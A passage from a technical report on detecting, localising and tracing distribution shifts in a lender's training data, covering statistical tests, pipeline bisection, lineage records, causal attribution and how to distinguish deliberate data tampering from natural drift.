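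Their fastest test uses the score, which measures how quickly the logarithm of the probability density changes as one variable changes and the others stay fixed. The test has five steps:

1. Fit a model of the joint distribution, such as a multivariate normal distribution, to each data set.
2. Compute the score of every variable in a sample of rows under both models.
3. For each variable, average the squared difference between its two scores.
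4. Repeat the calculation on mock pairs of data sets drawn from the pooled rows, to find how large each average becomes by chance.
5. If any variable exceeds its threshold, report a change and name the variable with the largest average.

The score depends only on the conditional distribution, because the log density of a row is the log density of one variable given the others plus the log density of the others, and the second term does not change when only that one variable changes. One pair of models is therefore enough to test every variable. In the experiments, a test took 0.04 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for a version that applied KS to the same models.

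Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors and shuffled one sensor's column in half the trials. They varied the mutual information between that sensor and the rest, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables. If they used natural logarithms, mutual information of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between two normal variables, and 0.01 to about 0.14. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that identified the right sensor, and recall is the share of attacks in which the test identified the right sensor.

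| Mutual information | Score test, precision | Score test, recall | Separate KS tests, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 86% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 55% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 13% | 0% |

A version that estimated the conditional distributions from similar rows, without a model, had higher recall (36%) when the dependence was weakest, but more than half of its alarms were false. With three shuffled sensors and a mutual information of 0.2, the score test's precision was 44% to 74%, even though it was given the number of sensors to flag.

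The test did much worse on real data because the data also drifted naturally. Kulinski and colleagues used records of household energy use, gas sensors and deaths from COVID-19, with a more flexible model and thresholds that allowed for ordinary change over time. The test identified the right variable in 4%, 2% and 0% of attacks, respectively. When they removed the drift by shuffling the rows before testing, the figures rose to 77%, 70% and 31%.

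### Removing variables until a classifier fails

A classifier that can tell old rows from new ones must be using variables that changed, alone or in combination. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, turn this into a search called DataFix:

1. Train a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to tell reference rows from batch rows, and measure its accuracy on rows held out from training.
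2. Convert the accuracy to an estimated distance between the two distributions, 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.
3. Rank the variables by how much they help the trees separate the two sets.
4. Remove the top variable, or several if the distance is large.
5. Repeat until the distance falls to 0.02, half the variables are gone or no variable stands out.
6. Plot the distance against the number of variables removed, and keep only the removals before the curve flattens.

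The repetition matters because a strongly altered variable can hide a slightly altered one. If one branch's incomes are in the wrong units and its ages are slightly off, the forest may use only income until the search removes it.

Barrabés and colleagues tested DataFix on twelve tables with 8 to 198,473 variables. They altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the variables in ten ways, such as adding noise, reversing values and shuffling columns. DataFix found the altered variables more accurately than eight other methods for nine of the ten kinds of alteration. The exception was replacing the true categories with predictions from similar rows. Methods that ranked variables by single-variable tests failed completely on shuffled columns.

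Two years later, Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, replaced the search with a neural network, FSL-Net. They trained it on 1,350 tables with simulated faults, so it can estimate how likely it is that each variable in a new table was altered, without further training. On the DataFix benchmark, its average F1-score was 0.894. It was about as accurate as DataFix and 36 times faster on average. On a table of 1,227 medical variables, it took two minutes, while DataFix took up to 13 hours. FSL-Net was worse than DataFix at detecting small amounts of added noise and at detecting numbers that had been replaced by predictions from similar rows.

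These results do not transfer easily to the lender. Most of the alterations affected every row of a column, whereas the faulty join shuffled 8% of the debts. As calculated earlier, even the best possible classifier using income and debt would be right only 51.0% of the time. That corresponds to a distance of 0.0198, just below the point at which DataFix stops, so the search would probably end before removing anything. The lender could lower the stopping point, but would then need a permutation test to separate a real distance from noise. Its table also has fewer variables than any example used to train FSL-Net, all of which had at least eight.

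### Why the tests cannot choose between income and debt

Even with unlimited rows, no test on income and debt alone can show which column the join shuffled. Suppose three applicants have incomes of 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 and debts of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, in that order. Moving each debt down one row, and the last to the top, gives these pairs:

(20,000, 15,000), (40,000, 5,000), (60,000, 10,000).

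Moving each income up one row, and the first income to the bottom, gives the same three pairs in a different order. Every shuffle of the debts has a matching shuffle of the incomes that gives the same pairs, so the two faults produce identical data apart from row order.

The conditional tests reflect this symmetry. In the shuffled batch, the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.55, which changes both the distribution of debt given income and the distribution of income given debt. If both variables are normal, the score statistic is about 0.017 for each, so sampling noise determines which is larger. A classifier search has the same problem, though it is less visible. Removing either column eliminates the difference, so the search stops after one removal and reports whichever column the forest ranked first. Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that with two variables, it is impossible to tell which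 is anomalous without prior knowledge.

A third variable can help identify which of the two columns changed. Suppose age has a correlation of 0.3 with debt and is also related to income. Shuffling the debts weakens the link between age and debt but not the link between age and income, and shuffling the incomes does the reverse. For the lender's fault, the correlation of age and debt would fall only to 0.275, which Fisher's test would detect about half the time. It can therefore be much harder to tell which column changed than to detect that the pair changed.

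It also requires an assumption, because debts attached to the wrong applicants look exactly like correct debts with all the other columns attached to the wrong applicants. Barrabés and colleagues assume that fewer than half the variables changed, and they show that the problem has no solution when a group of shuffled columns is as large as the rest. The lender could face this case if a join fetched income, debt and age together and attached them to the wrong people. Three columns would then no longer match the other three, and the lender could not tell from the rows which three had moved. The lender should report "income and debt no longer match" and use lineage or original documents to find out which is wrong.

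### Finding the rows

The lender may also want a list of suspect rows to check by hand. A density ratio measures how much more common a kind of row is in the batch than in the reference. If the two sets have equal numbers of rows and a well-calibrated classifier assigns a row probability c of coming from the batch, the ratio for that row is c / (1 − c).

Take the applicant with an income 1.5 standard deviations high and a debt 1.5 low. If income and debt are normal, this combination is about 23 times as common among shuffled rows as among correctly joined ones. Since 833 of the 10,000 rows were shuffled, the density ratio is

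0.9167 + 0.0833 × 23.4 = 2.9,

and the chance that this row was shuffled is 0.0833 × 23.4 / 2.9, or about 68%.

Few rows stand out so clearly. Even if the lender knew both distributions exactly and picked every row that was more likely than not to have been shuffled, it would pick only about 65 rows. About 45 of them would have been shuffled, and the lender would miss nearly 800 others. T² has lower precision. With a 1% threshold, it would pick about 150 rows, of which 55 would have been shuffled. Most shuffled rows still have a plausible debt, so row scores are useful for choosing examples to inspect but not for cleaning the batch. DataFix uses density ratios to choose rows and then replaces their values so that the batch resembles the reference, but this would also erase genuine drift.

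If the alarm came from an MMD test, the lender can use the witness function, the function whose average differs most between the batch and the reference. Apart from a scaling factor, its value at any point is the point's average similarity to batch rows minus its average similarity to reference rows. In the earlier example, where the reference contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the batch contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), the witness is 0.684 − 0.6065 = 0.078 at both batch points and −0.078 at both reference points. Positive values mark combinations the batch gained, and negative values mark those it lost. In the shuffled batch, the witness for the applicant above is only 0.004, or about 1.4 standard errors, so the lender should look for broad regions where the witness is high rather than rely on its value at one row.

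In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) look for rows to remove from one data set so that each variable becomes as important for prediction as it is in the other. They average each variable's importance over many decision trees that predict almost equally well, because a single tree can give an arbitrary answer. In this report's first table, employment predicts repayment in the reference data but not in the batch, so the method might select employed borrowers who defaulted and borrowers without a job who repaid. Those rows explain the change, but they may still be accurate.

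### Searching for subgroups

Faults often affect all the rows from one source, which makes the group much easier to find than its individual rows. Suppose the 833 shuffled debts all came from four of the lender's 50 branches, each with about 208 rows. Within each of these four branches, the correlation of income and debt falls from 0.60 to zero. By Fisher's test, that is a drop of about 7 standard errors, well beyond the 3.3 required after a Bonferroni correction for 50 branches. If the shuffled rows were instead spread evenly over all branches, the correlation in a typical branch would fall by only 0.7 standard errors, and no branch would stand out.

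If the lender does not know which grouping to try, it can search combinations of branch, employment status and age band, or train a shallow decision tree to separate old rows from new. Each final branch of the tree defines a readable subgroup, such as "rural, under 30, not employed". A tree that splits on one variable at a time may miss a change in the correlation between income and debt, so the lender should add the product of the two standardised variables as an input.

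Testing many subgroups will produce false alarms even in an unchanged batch. Fifty branches, two employment statuses and five age bands form 500 subgroups averaging 20 rows each, and testing them all at the 5% level would give about 25 false alarms. To limit these, the lender can search one half of the data and test only the most suspicious subgroups on the other half. Splitting the data leaves about 104 rows per branch in each half for the four faulty branches, and the fall in correlation would still be about 4.9 standard errors.

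### Describing a change in text

A reader could not interpret a list of changed embedding dimensions for the letters that explain each loan's purpose. Babbar and colleagues propose using a language model to describe texts by attributes people can understand, then comparing the data sets on those attributes. For example, the model's output for samples of old and new letters might suggest that the new ones mention redundancy more often.

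Such a description is only a hypothesis, and the lender can measure how well it holds:

1. Set aside 500 letters from each set that the model did not see when it made the suggestion.
2. Mix them, and have a model mark every letter that mentions redundancy, without showing it which set the letter came from.
3. Compare the shares. If the model marks 60 old letters and 110 new ones, the share has risen from 12% to 22%, or by about 4.2 standard errors.
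4. Have people read a random sample of the letters to measure the model's accuracy.

Suppose the readers find that the model marks 90% of the letters that mention redundancy and wrongly marks 5% of the others. The true rise is then 10 / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 11.8 percentage points. A correct description may cover only part of the change, so the lender can remove the letters that mention redundancy from both sets and repeat the test on the embeddings. If the test still raises an alarm, the remaining letters differ in some other way.

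### Dating the change

An alarm usually comes later than the change it detects. In one experiment, Kulinski and colleagues moved a window along simulated data 50 rows at a time. The average delay between the first altered row entering the window and the alarm was up to 3.3 steps, or about 170 rows. Larger windows were better at finding most of the altered sensors but gave more false alarms.

On a CUSUM chart, a simple estimate of the starting date is the first batch after the sum was last at zero. In the earlier example, the alarm came in week 7, but the sum was last at zero in week 2, so the rise in applicants without a job probably began in week 3.

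To find the date within a batch, the lender can search for a change point:

1. Sort the rows by the time the pipeline processed them.
2. For each row, compute a number that reflects the suspected change. For the shuffled debts, this can be standardised income times standardised debt, which averages 0.6 in correctly joined rows and zero in shuffled ones.
3. At every possible split, compare the average before it with the average after it, and divide by the standard error.
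4. Take the split with the largest difference as the estimated date.
5. Shuffle the order of the rows many times, keeping households together, and repeat steps 3 and 4 to learn how large the biggest difference becomes by chance.

If a fault starts and ends within the batch, the lender should compare every stretch of consecutive rows with the rest of the batch. If the 833 shuffled rows were consecutive, the average product in that stretch would be about 16 standard errors below the average elsewhere, compared with 5.3 standard errors for Fisher's test on the whole batch. The estimated start would typically be within a few dozen rows of the true start. If the shuffled rows were scattered through the week, sorting by time would not help find them.

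Applications can wait before the pipeline processes them, so searching by processing time can give different results from searching by application date. The lender should run both searches and correct the threshold for running two.

Change-point searches also assume an abrupt change. If the share of applicants without a job rose steadily for 20 weeks, the largest standardised difference would be at the midpoint, so the search would date the change to about week 10, although the rise began in week 1. The lender should plot the weekly values before accepting a date.

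## Tracing the change to a source or step in the pipeline

Once the lender knows which rows' incomes changed and since when, it still has to find out why. In the earlier batch, one branch, with 20% of the rows, had monthly instead of yearly incomes, which raised the KS distance D to 0.20. The branch may have installed new software that sends monthly figures. Or it may have always sent monthly figures, and the step in the lender's pipeline that multiplied them by 12 may have stopped doing so. The training rows look the same either way, but the lender has to call the branch in the first case and repair its own code in the second.

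The search has three stages, starting with the cheapest:

1. Split the batch by source, ingest time (when a row entered the data set) and code version, and repeat the test in each group.
2. Repeat the test on the stored output of earlier steps, to find where the change first appears.
3. Run old code on new data and new code on old data, to see which of them the change follows.

### Splitting by source, time and code version

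Suppose the rows arrive evenly over five working days, and the branch also supplied 2,000 of the reference rows. Ignoring sampling noise, the splits give:

| Rows compared | D for income | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| This branch, batch against reference | 1.00 | 0.043 |
| All other branches, batch against reference | 0 | 0.021 |
| Monday's rows against the whole reference | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| Friday's rows against the whole reference | 0.20 | 0.033 |

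The change is associated with the branch rather than the day. The branch's mean income also fell from 40,000 to 3,333, and every percentile fell by the same factor of 12. No real change in the applicants would do that, so the lender can suspect a unit error before checking the code.

Splits can overlap. If the branch uploaded all its files on Fridays, Friday would stand out too. The lender would then have to check the other branches' Friday rows before suspecting that something that day caused the change.

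Splitting a batch by code version works only if the batch contains more than one version. If the lender released new code on the Sunday before, every row went through it, so the split can't show whether the release caused the change. A gradual release is more informative because it provides rows from both versions. Leest and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on model testing, record a version with each row because old and new code often run side by side for a while. The comparison is fair only if both versions processed similar applicants, so the lender should assign rows to versions at random rather than upgrade the city branches first.

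### Bisecting the pipeline

Suppose the pipeline has 16 steps in a line and stores the output of each. The lender first compares the branch's new raw files with its old ones. If they already differ, the change came from outside the pipeline. If they match, one of the 16 steps introduced the difference. Checking the steps in order could take 15 comparisons, but bisection, which halves the list of suspects each time, needs four. If step 6 is the one that should multiply by 12, the search runs as follows:

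1. Compare the output of step 8 for the batch with the output of step 8 for the reference. They differ, so the fault is in steps 1 to 8.
2. Compare the outputs of step 4. Both are monthly, so they match, and the fault is in steps 5 to 8.
3. Compare the outputs of step 6. They differ, so the fault is in step 5 or 6.
4. Compare the outputs of step 5. They match, so the fault is in step 6.

A linear pipeline of 1,000 steps would need only ten comparisons. If the pipeline joins several tables, the lender tests each input to the join and follows the one that changed.

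The same applicants appear in every output, so sampling noise is nearly the same at each step and the four p-values are not independent evidence. The lender should instead look for the step where D jumps, which for the branch is a jump from 0 to 1.00.

Bisection is reliable only if a change stays visible once it has appeared. A step that groups incomes into broad bands can hide a small shift until a later step uses the exact values again, and the search would then identify the wrong step. If two steps are faulty, the search normally finds the earlier one, so the lender should repeat the test after fixing it.

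### Replaying old and new code

Bisection locates a step, but the step's output may have changed because of its code or because of something it read. Replay separates the two. The table shows the branch's mean income under each combination:

| Code | Raw files | If the branch's files changed | If the lender's code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Old | New | 3,333 | 40,000 |
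| New | Old | 40,000 | 3,333 |
| New | New | 3,333 | 3,333 |

Both versions of the code run on the same applicants, so the lender can compare the results row by row and needs no p-value.

Sometimes the two changes cause an error only in combination. Suppose incomes in the branch's new files contain a comma, such as "40,000", and the lender's new code reads a comma as a decimal point. The old code ignored commas and the old files had none, so replaying the new files through the old code gives correct incomes, as does replaying the old files through the new code. Only the new code on the new files turns 40,000 into 40. Reversing either change would repair the batch.

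Running the old code on the old files is the control, and it should reproduce the stored reference output exactly. If it doesn't, something the lender failed to record, such as a currency table or a library version, also affects the result, and the other replays are unreliable until the lender finds it.

Old code often no longer runs, in which case Leest and colleagues compare recorded inputs with recorded outputs to see whether the same source values now produce different results. In their example, a lookup table turns payment-method numbers into payment types, so a change in the table appears in the records as the same number producing a different type. The lender could store each raw income beside the processed one. If the ratio of processed to raw income was 12 in the reference and is 1 in the batch, the code changed. If the ratio was 1 in both, the branch's files changed.

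### What the lender must have recorded

All three stages depend on lineage, the record of which sources and processing steps produced each piece of data. The lender has to collect it as the data pass through:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Source file, ingest time and code version of each row | Splitting the batch |
| Output of each step | Bisection |
| Raw files, old code, settings and lookup tables | Replay |
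| Raw value beside the processed value | Checking a step whose old code no longer runs |
| Whether each join found a match | Recognising a failed join |
| Whether a value was missing before the pipeline filled it in | Recognising new gaps in the source |
| Age of the source snapshot behind each row | Recognising out-of-date data |

The last three come from Leest and colleagues. One of these columns can be enough to identify the cause of a change when the values themselves are not. In the lender's first example, the number of applicants recorded as not employed rose from 2,000 to 3,000, either because a factory had closed or because a join had failed. The number of unmatched rows would rise by 1,000 in the same batch if the join had failed, but would not change if a factory had closed.

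Standard tools collect part of this information. The project page for TensorFlow's *TFX*, the framework that works with TensorFlow Data Validation, describes a metadata store that records every run of a pipeline component, along with its input and output data sets and its settings. TFX is still under development, and the notes for *TFX 1.21.0 Release* list support for TensorFlow 2.21 and a new way to search the lineage graph when one of the store's usual software components is missing.

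Lineage tools can show which run produced a table, but rarely which file a row came from. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) notes that current lineage tools work with tables or columns, and calls lineage for single observations an open problem. The lender itself should therefore carry the row-level fields through the pipeline.

Lineage also helps find the person who can repair the fault. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, describes a system that checks whether an unhealthy table is at fault or depends on another table whose data never arrived. In the second case, the issue can be passed to the owner of the upstream table.

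### A missing fare component at Uber

Uber's *D3* (2023) describes an incident the company had without such checks. A data set that trains its pricing models was missing one component of the fare in 10% of sessions in major US cities. The cause was an experiment in the app that logged fares differently. A data scientist found the problem manually after 45 days. Uber estimated from simulations that an incident of that size would cost millions of dollars.

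A statistical test would have detected the fault easily. If the component had been complete before, a rise to 10% missing in a batch of 10,000 rows would give a chi-square value above 1,000, against a threshold of 3.84. The problem was more likely that nobody was testing that column. Uber reviewed its data incidents from 2022 and found that those with partly missing data took five times as long to detect as complete outages, and that checks for drift in single columns could have caught almost half of all the incidents.

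D3, the system Uber built in response, computes statistics for each column every day, such as the share of missing values, and compares them with a forecast based on the previous 90 days. It does this separately for each city and for each combination of app version and operating system, because faults often start in one city or with one release. An alarm therefore points to a likely source. The drawback is that small groups produce more false alarms, as with the lender's branches.

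Uber reports that the average time to detect an incident fell to two days, more than 20 times faster than before. The company had detected only a handful of production issues this way, and the comparison may rest largely on the one long incident of 45 days, since 45 divided by 2 is 22.5. The gain is plausible, but the factor is not a reliable estimate of what another company would achieve.

Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (October 2025) describes a monitoring system called Hue and does not mention D3. Hue compares the variables that reach a live model with those in training or past production data, and can split these variables by region or by the program that requested the prediction. In high-risk cases, Uber can block a new model's release until engineers resolve the problem.

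### Dividing a change among its causes

The lender wrote its own pipeline, so it knows which step feeds which. Changes in the population also have causes, but these are harder to see, and several may change at once. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, divide a change among them. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable:

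P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ).

Each factor is called a causal mechanism, and the method assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. To measure a mechanism's contribution, the analyst replaces its old version with the new one and records how much the quantity of interest changes.

Suppose employment affects repayment. In the reference data, 20% of applicants are not employed, and the default rates are 7.5% for employed applicants and 20% for the others, or 10% overall. In a new batch, 30% are not employed, and the default rates are 10% and 25%. The overall rate is now

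0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 14.5%.

To divide the rise of 4.5 percentage points, the lender might first replace only the employment shares. That gives 0.70 × 0.075 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 11.25%, a rise of 1.25 points, and the new default rates then add the other 3.25. Replacing the default rates first gives a different division:

| Order of replacement | Points from employment | Points from repayment given employment |
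|---|---|---|
| Employment first | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Repayment first | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Average | 1.375 | 3.125 |

The order of replacement matters because extra applicants without a job raise the default rate more once that group has become riskier. Averaging each variable's contribution over all orders gives its Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. The contributions always add up to the whole change. The lender's six variables can be replaced in 720 orders, but these involve only 64 combinations of old and new mechanisms.

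The division depends on what the lender wants to explain. For a change in the whole joint distribution, Budhathoki and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums the new share times ln(new share / old share) over all combinations of values. It splits exactly into one term per mechanism, so no averaging is necessary. In the example, employment contributes 0.028 of the total 0.033, or about 85%. Yet employment accounts for only 31% of the rise in defaults, so a lender that ranked mechanisms by how much they changed the data would start with the one that contributed less to that rise.

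Because of sampling noise, even an unchanged mechanism gets a small estimated contribution. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable still differs between the two periods once its direct causes are held fixed, and assign its mechanism a contribution of zero if it doesn't. Their simulations show that the estimates depend on how well the analyst models each mechanism. With 500 rows and the correct linear model, the errors in the contributions added up to 0.29 on average, when each changed mechanism shifted its variable by between 1 and 5. A flexible model based on decision trees did worse, even with more rows.

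### What a wrong causal graph does

Suppose only employment changes. The share of applicants without a job rises from 20% to 30%, each group defaults at its old rate, and the overall default rate rises from 10% to 11.25%. If the analyst draws the arrow from employment to repayment, the method attributes the whole 1.25-point rise to employment. If the analyst draws the arrow the other way, repayment has no causes in the graph, so the method attributes the whole rise to repayment. The lender would then conclude that borrowers had become less reliable, although each group's default rate stayed the same.

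The reversed graph also makes one change look like two. The share of defaulters without a job rises from 40% to 53%, so "employment given repayment" appears to have changed too.

Applicants give their employment status before they repay, so the arrow between the two cannot point the other way. The direction between income and debt is harder to determine, and data from one period usually fit several graphs equally well. Budhathoki and colleagues leave the effect of errors in the graph to further research. They also exclude adversarial changes, which may not follow the division into mechanisms, so the lender should not use the method to rule out tampering in a batch.

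Identifying which mechanism changed still doesn't show whether the change happened in the world or in the pipeline. In the monthly-income batch, the method would correctly detect a change in the distribution of income given its causes, but that distribution would also have changed if everyone at the branch had taken a pay cut.

### Attributing a loss of performance

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply the same averaging to a model's errors. They replace mechanisms one at a time and estimate the model's loss on each mixture by giving some reference rows more weight than others. A simple case shows why this differs from attributing the shift itself. Suppose a model predicts Y as φX. The mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and the true slope moves from θ₁ to θ₂. The part of the rise in squared error that comes from X is

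½(μ₂² − μ₁²) × [(θ₂ − φ)² + (θ₁ − φ)²].

If the slope stays the same and the model estimates it correctly, the expression in square brackets is zero. X then contributes nothing to the loss, however far it moves, whereas the divergence used by Budhathoki and colleagues would grow with the square of that distance.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using data on patients from the US Midwest from which they had removed many older patients. When they tested it on patients from the South, the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss of performance by 36.6%, more than retraining on all the available data did. The example shows that an attribution can suggest a useful repair. It is weaker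 evidence that the method finds unknown causes, because the researchers had created the age shift.

When they deliberately pointed the arrow the wrong way, the method attributed part of the change in performance to each factor. They also point out that the two directions can produce identical changes in performance, so the performance figures cannot reveal the mistake.

Reweighting also requires every kind of new row to occur in the reference data, which limits its use for pipeline faults. If no reference applicant at the branch earned less than 12,000, no set of weights can reproduce a batch of incomes around 3,333.

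### System maps and their three questions

The 2025 paper by Leest and colleagues proposes joining the pipeline and the population in one causal graph, which they call an ML system map. The pipeline half is easier to draw, since each output depends on the inputs and settings that the code reads. The settings and conditions that affect a step, such as a model version, the age of the data or the rate of parsing errors, have their own place in the map, so a change can trace back to them. An engineer who receives an alarm works through three questions:

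1. Which subsystem is responsible, and which team should investigate?
2. Which component inside that subsystem could have introduced the shift?
3. If nothing inside explains it, could a natural change in the outside world?

The extra 1,000 applicants without a job already appear in the variables that the data pipeline delivers, so the engineer starts with the pipeline and checks the join. If the share of unmatched rows rose in the same week, the engineer has found the source. If the pipeline's records show no change, the engineer checks outside variables, such as redundancies near the affected branches. If these also rose, the engineer can use the map to explain the shift as drift.

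If neither the pipeline's records nor any known outside cause changed, the result is "cannot determine". The cause may be an unmeasured fault or an unrecorded outside event. Without this category, engineers under time pressure might treat every shift without a known fault as natural. Finding one cause doesn't rule out another, since a factory can close in the same week that a join fails.

Leest and colleagues propose the maps but report no experiments with them. They acknowledge that the records the maps need, which run from the first source table to the final decision, are expensive to collect and to keep aligned in time. A lender could start by mapping only the variables its model depends on most.

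### When the population and the pipeline both change

In the 2026 study by Leest and colleagues, the music-streaming example also had a third scenario, in which users became less active and the join failed at the same time. The table adds it to the two described earlier and shows the average error in the estimated F1-score over 30 draws:

| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
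|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting gives more weight to reference users who resemble the current ones. After the join fails, many current users show zero activity, so the method favors reference users who really had stopped listening and were likely to cancel, even though most of the affected users were still listening. Optimal transport fails in the opposite case. It moves the recorded values but keeps the old outcomes, which is right for a failed join but wrong when less active users really are more likely to leave. With both changes present, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

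The study's remedy is to reproduce each change separately on labelled reference data. The lender would apply the known fault to the reference rows, for example by dividing the branch's incomes by 12. It would then reweight those rows to match the current applicants, using only variables the fault did not affect, such as age, run the model on the reweighted rows, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

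This combination usually gave the smallest errors. On data from LendingClub, a US lending platform, with values or groups of variables missing, its estimates of the model's accuracy were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for assuming no change. For the F1-score on the same data, however, assuming no change gave slightly smaller errors (2.9 points against 3.4).

The same method can estimate the benefit of a repair before anyone makes it. In week 9 of the simulated twelve-week case, correcting an error in monetary units would have improved the model far more than any other repair. The combined method ranked that repair first, while a version that did not account for the change in the population estimated that the repair would slightly harm the model.

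Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults, and in their main experiments they specified which ones were present as input to the method. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the errors grew as more were left out, so the method depends on the lineage records.

### Responding to each cause

If the cause is a pipeline fault, the lender should repair the source or step and rebuild the affected rows from the raw files. Multiplying the final incomes by 12 is riskier, because someone at the branch may already have corrected a few by hand. If the fault began three weeks before the alarm, the lender has 6,000 rows to rebuild. The lender then has to trace lineage forwards as well as backwards to find every snapshot and model that used those rows. After retraining the models, the lender should rerun the original test on the rebuilt batches.

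It should also remove the faulty batches from the history that sets its alarm thresholds, or the next unit error will look more normal than this one. D3 does this by excluding values from its later forecasts once a user has confirmed them as real faults. A new rule can catch a repeat sooner, for example by requiring each branch's median income to stay within a factor of three of its past value.

If the cause is drift, the rows are correct and belong in the training set. Whether to retrain depends on whether the change will last. Leest and colleagues distinguish a passing event, such as a service outage that has ended, from a persistent change that the model needs to learn. For the lender, a month of unusual applications after a flood may not justify retraining, but the permanent closure of a large employer probably does. If the model does badly on a group that used to be rare, collecting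 more rows from that group may help more than retraining on whatever rows have arrived, as it did in the hospital example.

When a fault and drift occur together, the lender should repair the fault first, repeat the tests, and retrain only if a shift remains.

If the cause is still unknown, or the rows show signs of deliberate tampering, the lender should quarantine them by storing them unaltered, with their lineage and a signed hash, and keeping them out of every training run. It can train on the rest of the batch if that passes the tests without them. But leaving out a branch with 20% of the applicants also changes the training set, and if those applicants differ from the others, the model may do worse on them. The lender should therefore check the model's results for that branch separately until it has released or rejected the rows.

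## Telling tampering from drift, and what tampering escapes the tests

Even after tracing a change to particular rows, the lender may not know whether someone made it on purpose. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies gives a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and substantially.

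### Why speed is weak evidence

Data can change suddenly without tampering. In the agencies' example, a switch from miles to kilometres makes every new recorded distance 1.6 times as large overnight. The lender's branch that reported monthly incomes raised D to 0.20 in a single batch. Real conditions can also change in a day, as when a large employer closes.

Tampering can also be slow and imitate real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that existing drift detectors cannot tell the two apart because they measure how much the data have changed without examining what the new rows contain. An attacker may supply single false rows from several sources, or a group of false rows that form a consistent pattern. Outlier detectors miss the group because no row in it stands out from the others.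 An attacker can also add false rows that contradict real drift while it is happening, so that the model adapts too slowly.

Suppose the employee who relabels repaid loans as "not employed" alters 50 more rows each week. After twenty weeks the batch contains the same 1,000 false values as before, but the share has risen by only half a percentage point a week. A comparison with the previous batch has the same 14% chance of an alarm as in the earlier example of slow drift. (A change can also fall into the blind spots of the lender's comparison windows.)

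The rule also ignores how rare attacks are. Suppose the lender has investigated 100 shifts over the years, with these invented results:

| Cause | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 10 | 50 |
| Pipeline fault | 34 | 4 |
| Tampering | 1 | 1 |

An abrupt shift has a 76% chance of being a fault. Abrupt and gradual shifts each have about a 2% chance of being tampering. In this history, the speed of a shift helps the lender separate drift from faults but hardly helps it identify tampering. Even if both cases of tampering had been abrupt, they would have made up only 2 of 46 abrupt shifts.

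### Evidence of intent

Drift cannot alter a file the lender has already stored, so if a snapshot no longer matches its signed hash, the cause must be a fault or a person. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to check the database's certificate at every training run, and to stop the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

The lender can then compare the altered snapshot with a backup, row by row. Suppose 1,000 borrowers were changed from "employed" to "not employed", and all of them repaid. Since 7.5% of employed borrowers default, a random fault would have altered the rows of about 75 defaulters. The chance of it altering none is 0.925¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴, so something selected the rows by their outcome. With only 100 altered rows, the chance would still be about 1 in 2,400.

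The cause could still be accidental. A migration script that processed only paid-off loans would select the same rows. The lender should rule out its own code, by bisection and replay, before accusing anyone.

A common origin is further evidence of tampering. Suppose 40 of 100 suspect applications came through one employee's account, which normally enters one application in 200. At that rate, the lender would expect fewer than one of the 100 to come from that account, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the employee's computer may have faulty software, or someone else may have the password. Login records and a comparison with other accounts on the same software can help separate these explanations.

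False rows may also resemble one another, because someone produced them together. Their letters about the loan's purpose might be worded almost identically, or their debts might match to the last euro. The agencies recommend approximate matching and clustering to find such near-duplicates. Faults can also repeat values, for instance when a form fills in a default, so the lender should check whether the repeated details are true.

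The lender can also ask who gains from the changed labels. If the relabelled loans make the model more generous to applicants without a job, and several such applicants then apply with the same employee's help, there is a plausible motive for the edits. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, warns against assuming that whoever benefits is responsible, because Google had seen many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished.

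Evidence of this kind has to be strong because tampering is unlikely to begin with. In the invented history, the odds that an abrupt shift is tampering are 1 to 44. If a concentration of rows in one account is 100 times as likely under tampering as under the other causes, the odds become 100 to 44, a probability of 69%. A second, independent sign that is ten times as likely under tampering raises the probability to 96%. The lender can rarely estimate these ratios well, but the calculation shows why it should look for a second kind of evidence before acting against a person.

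### The attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". At least four such large-scale attempts took place between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

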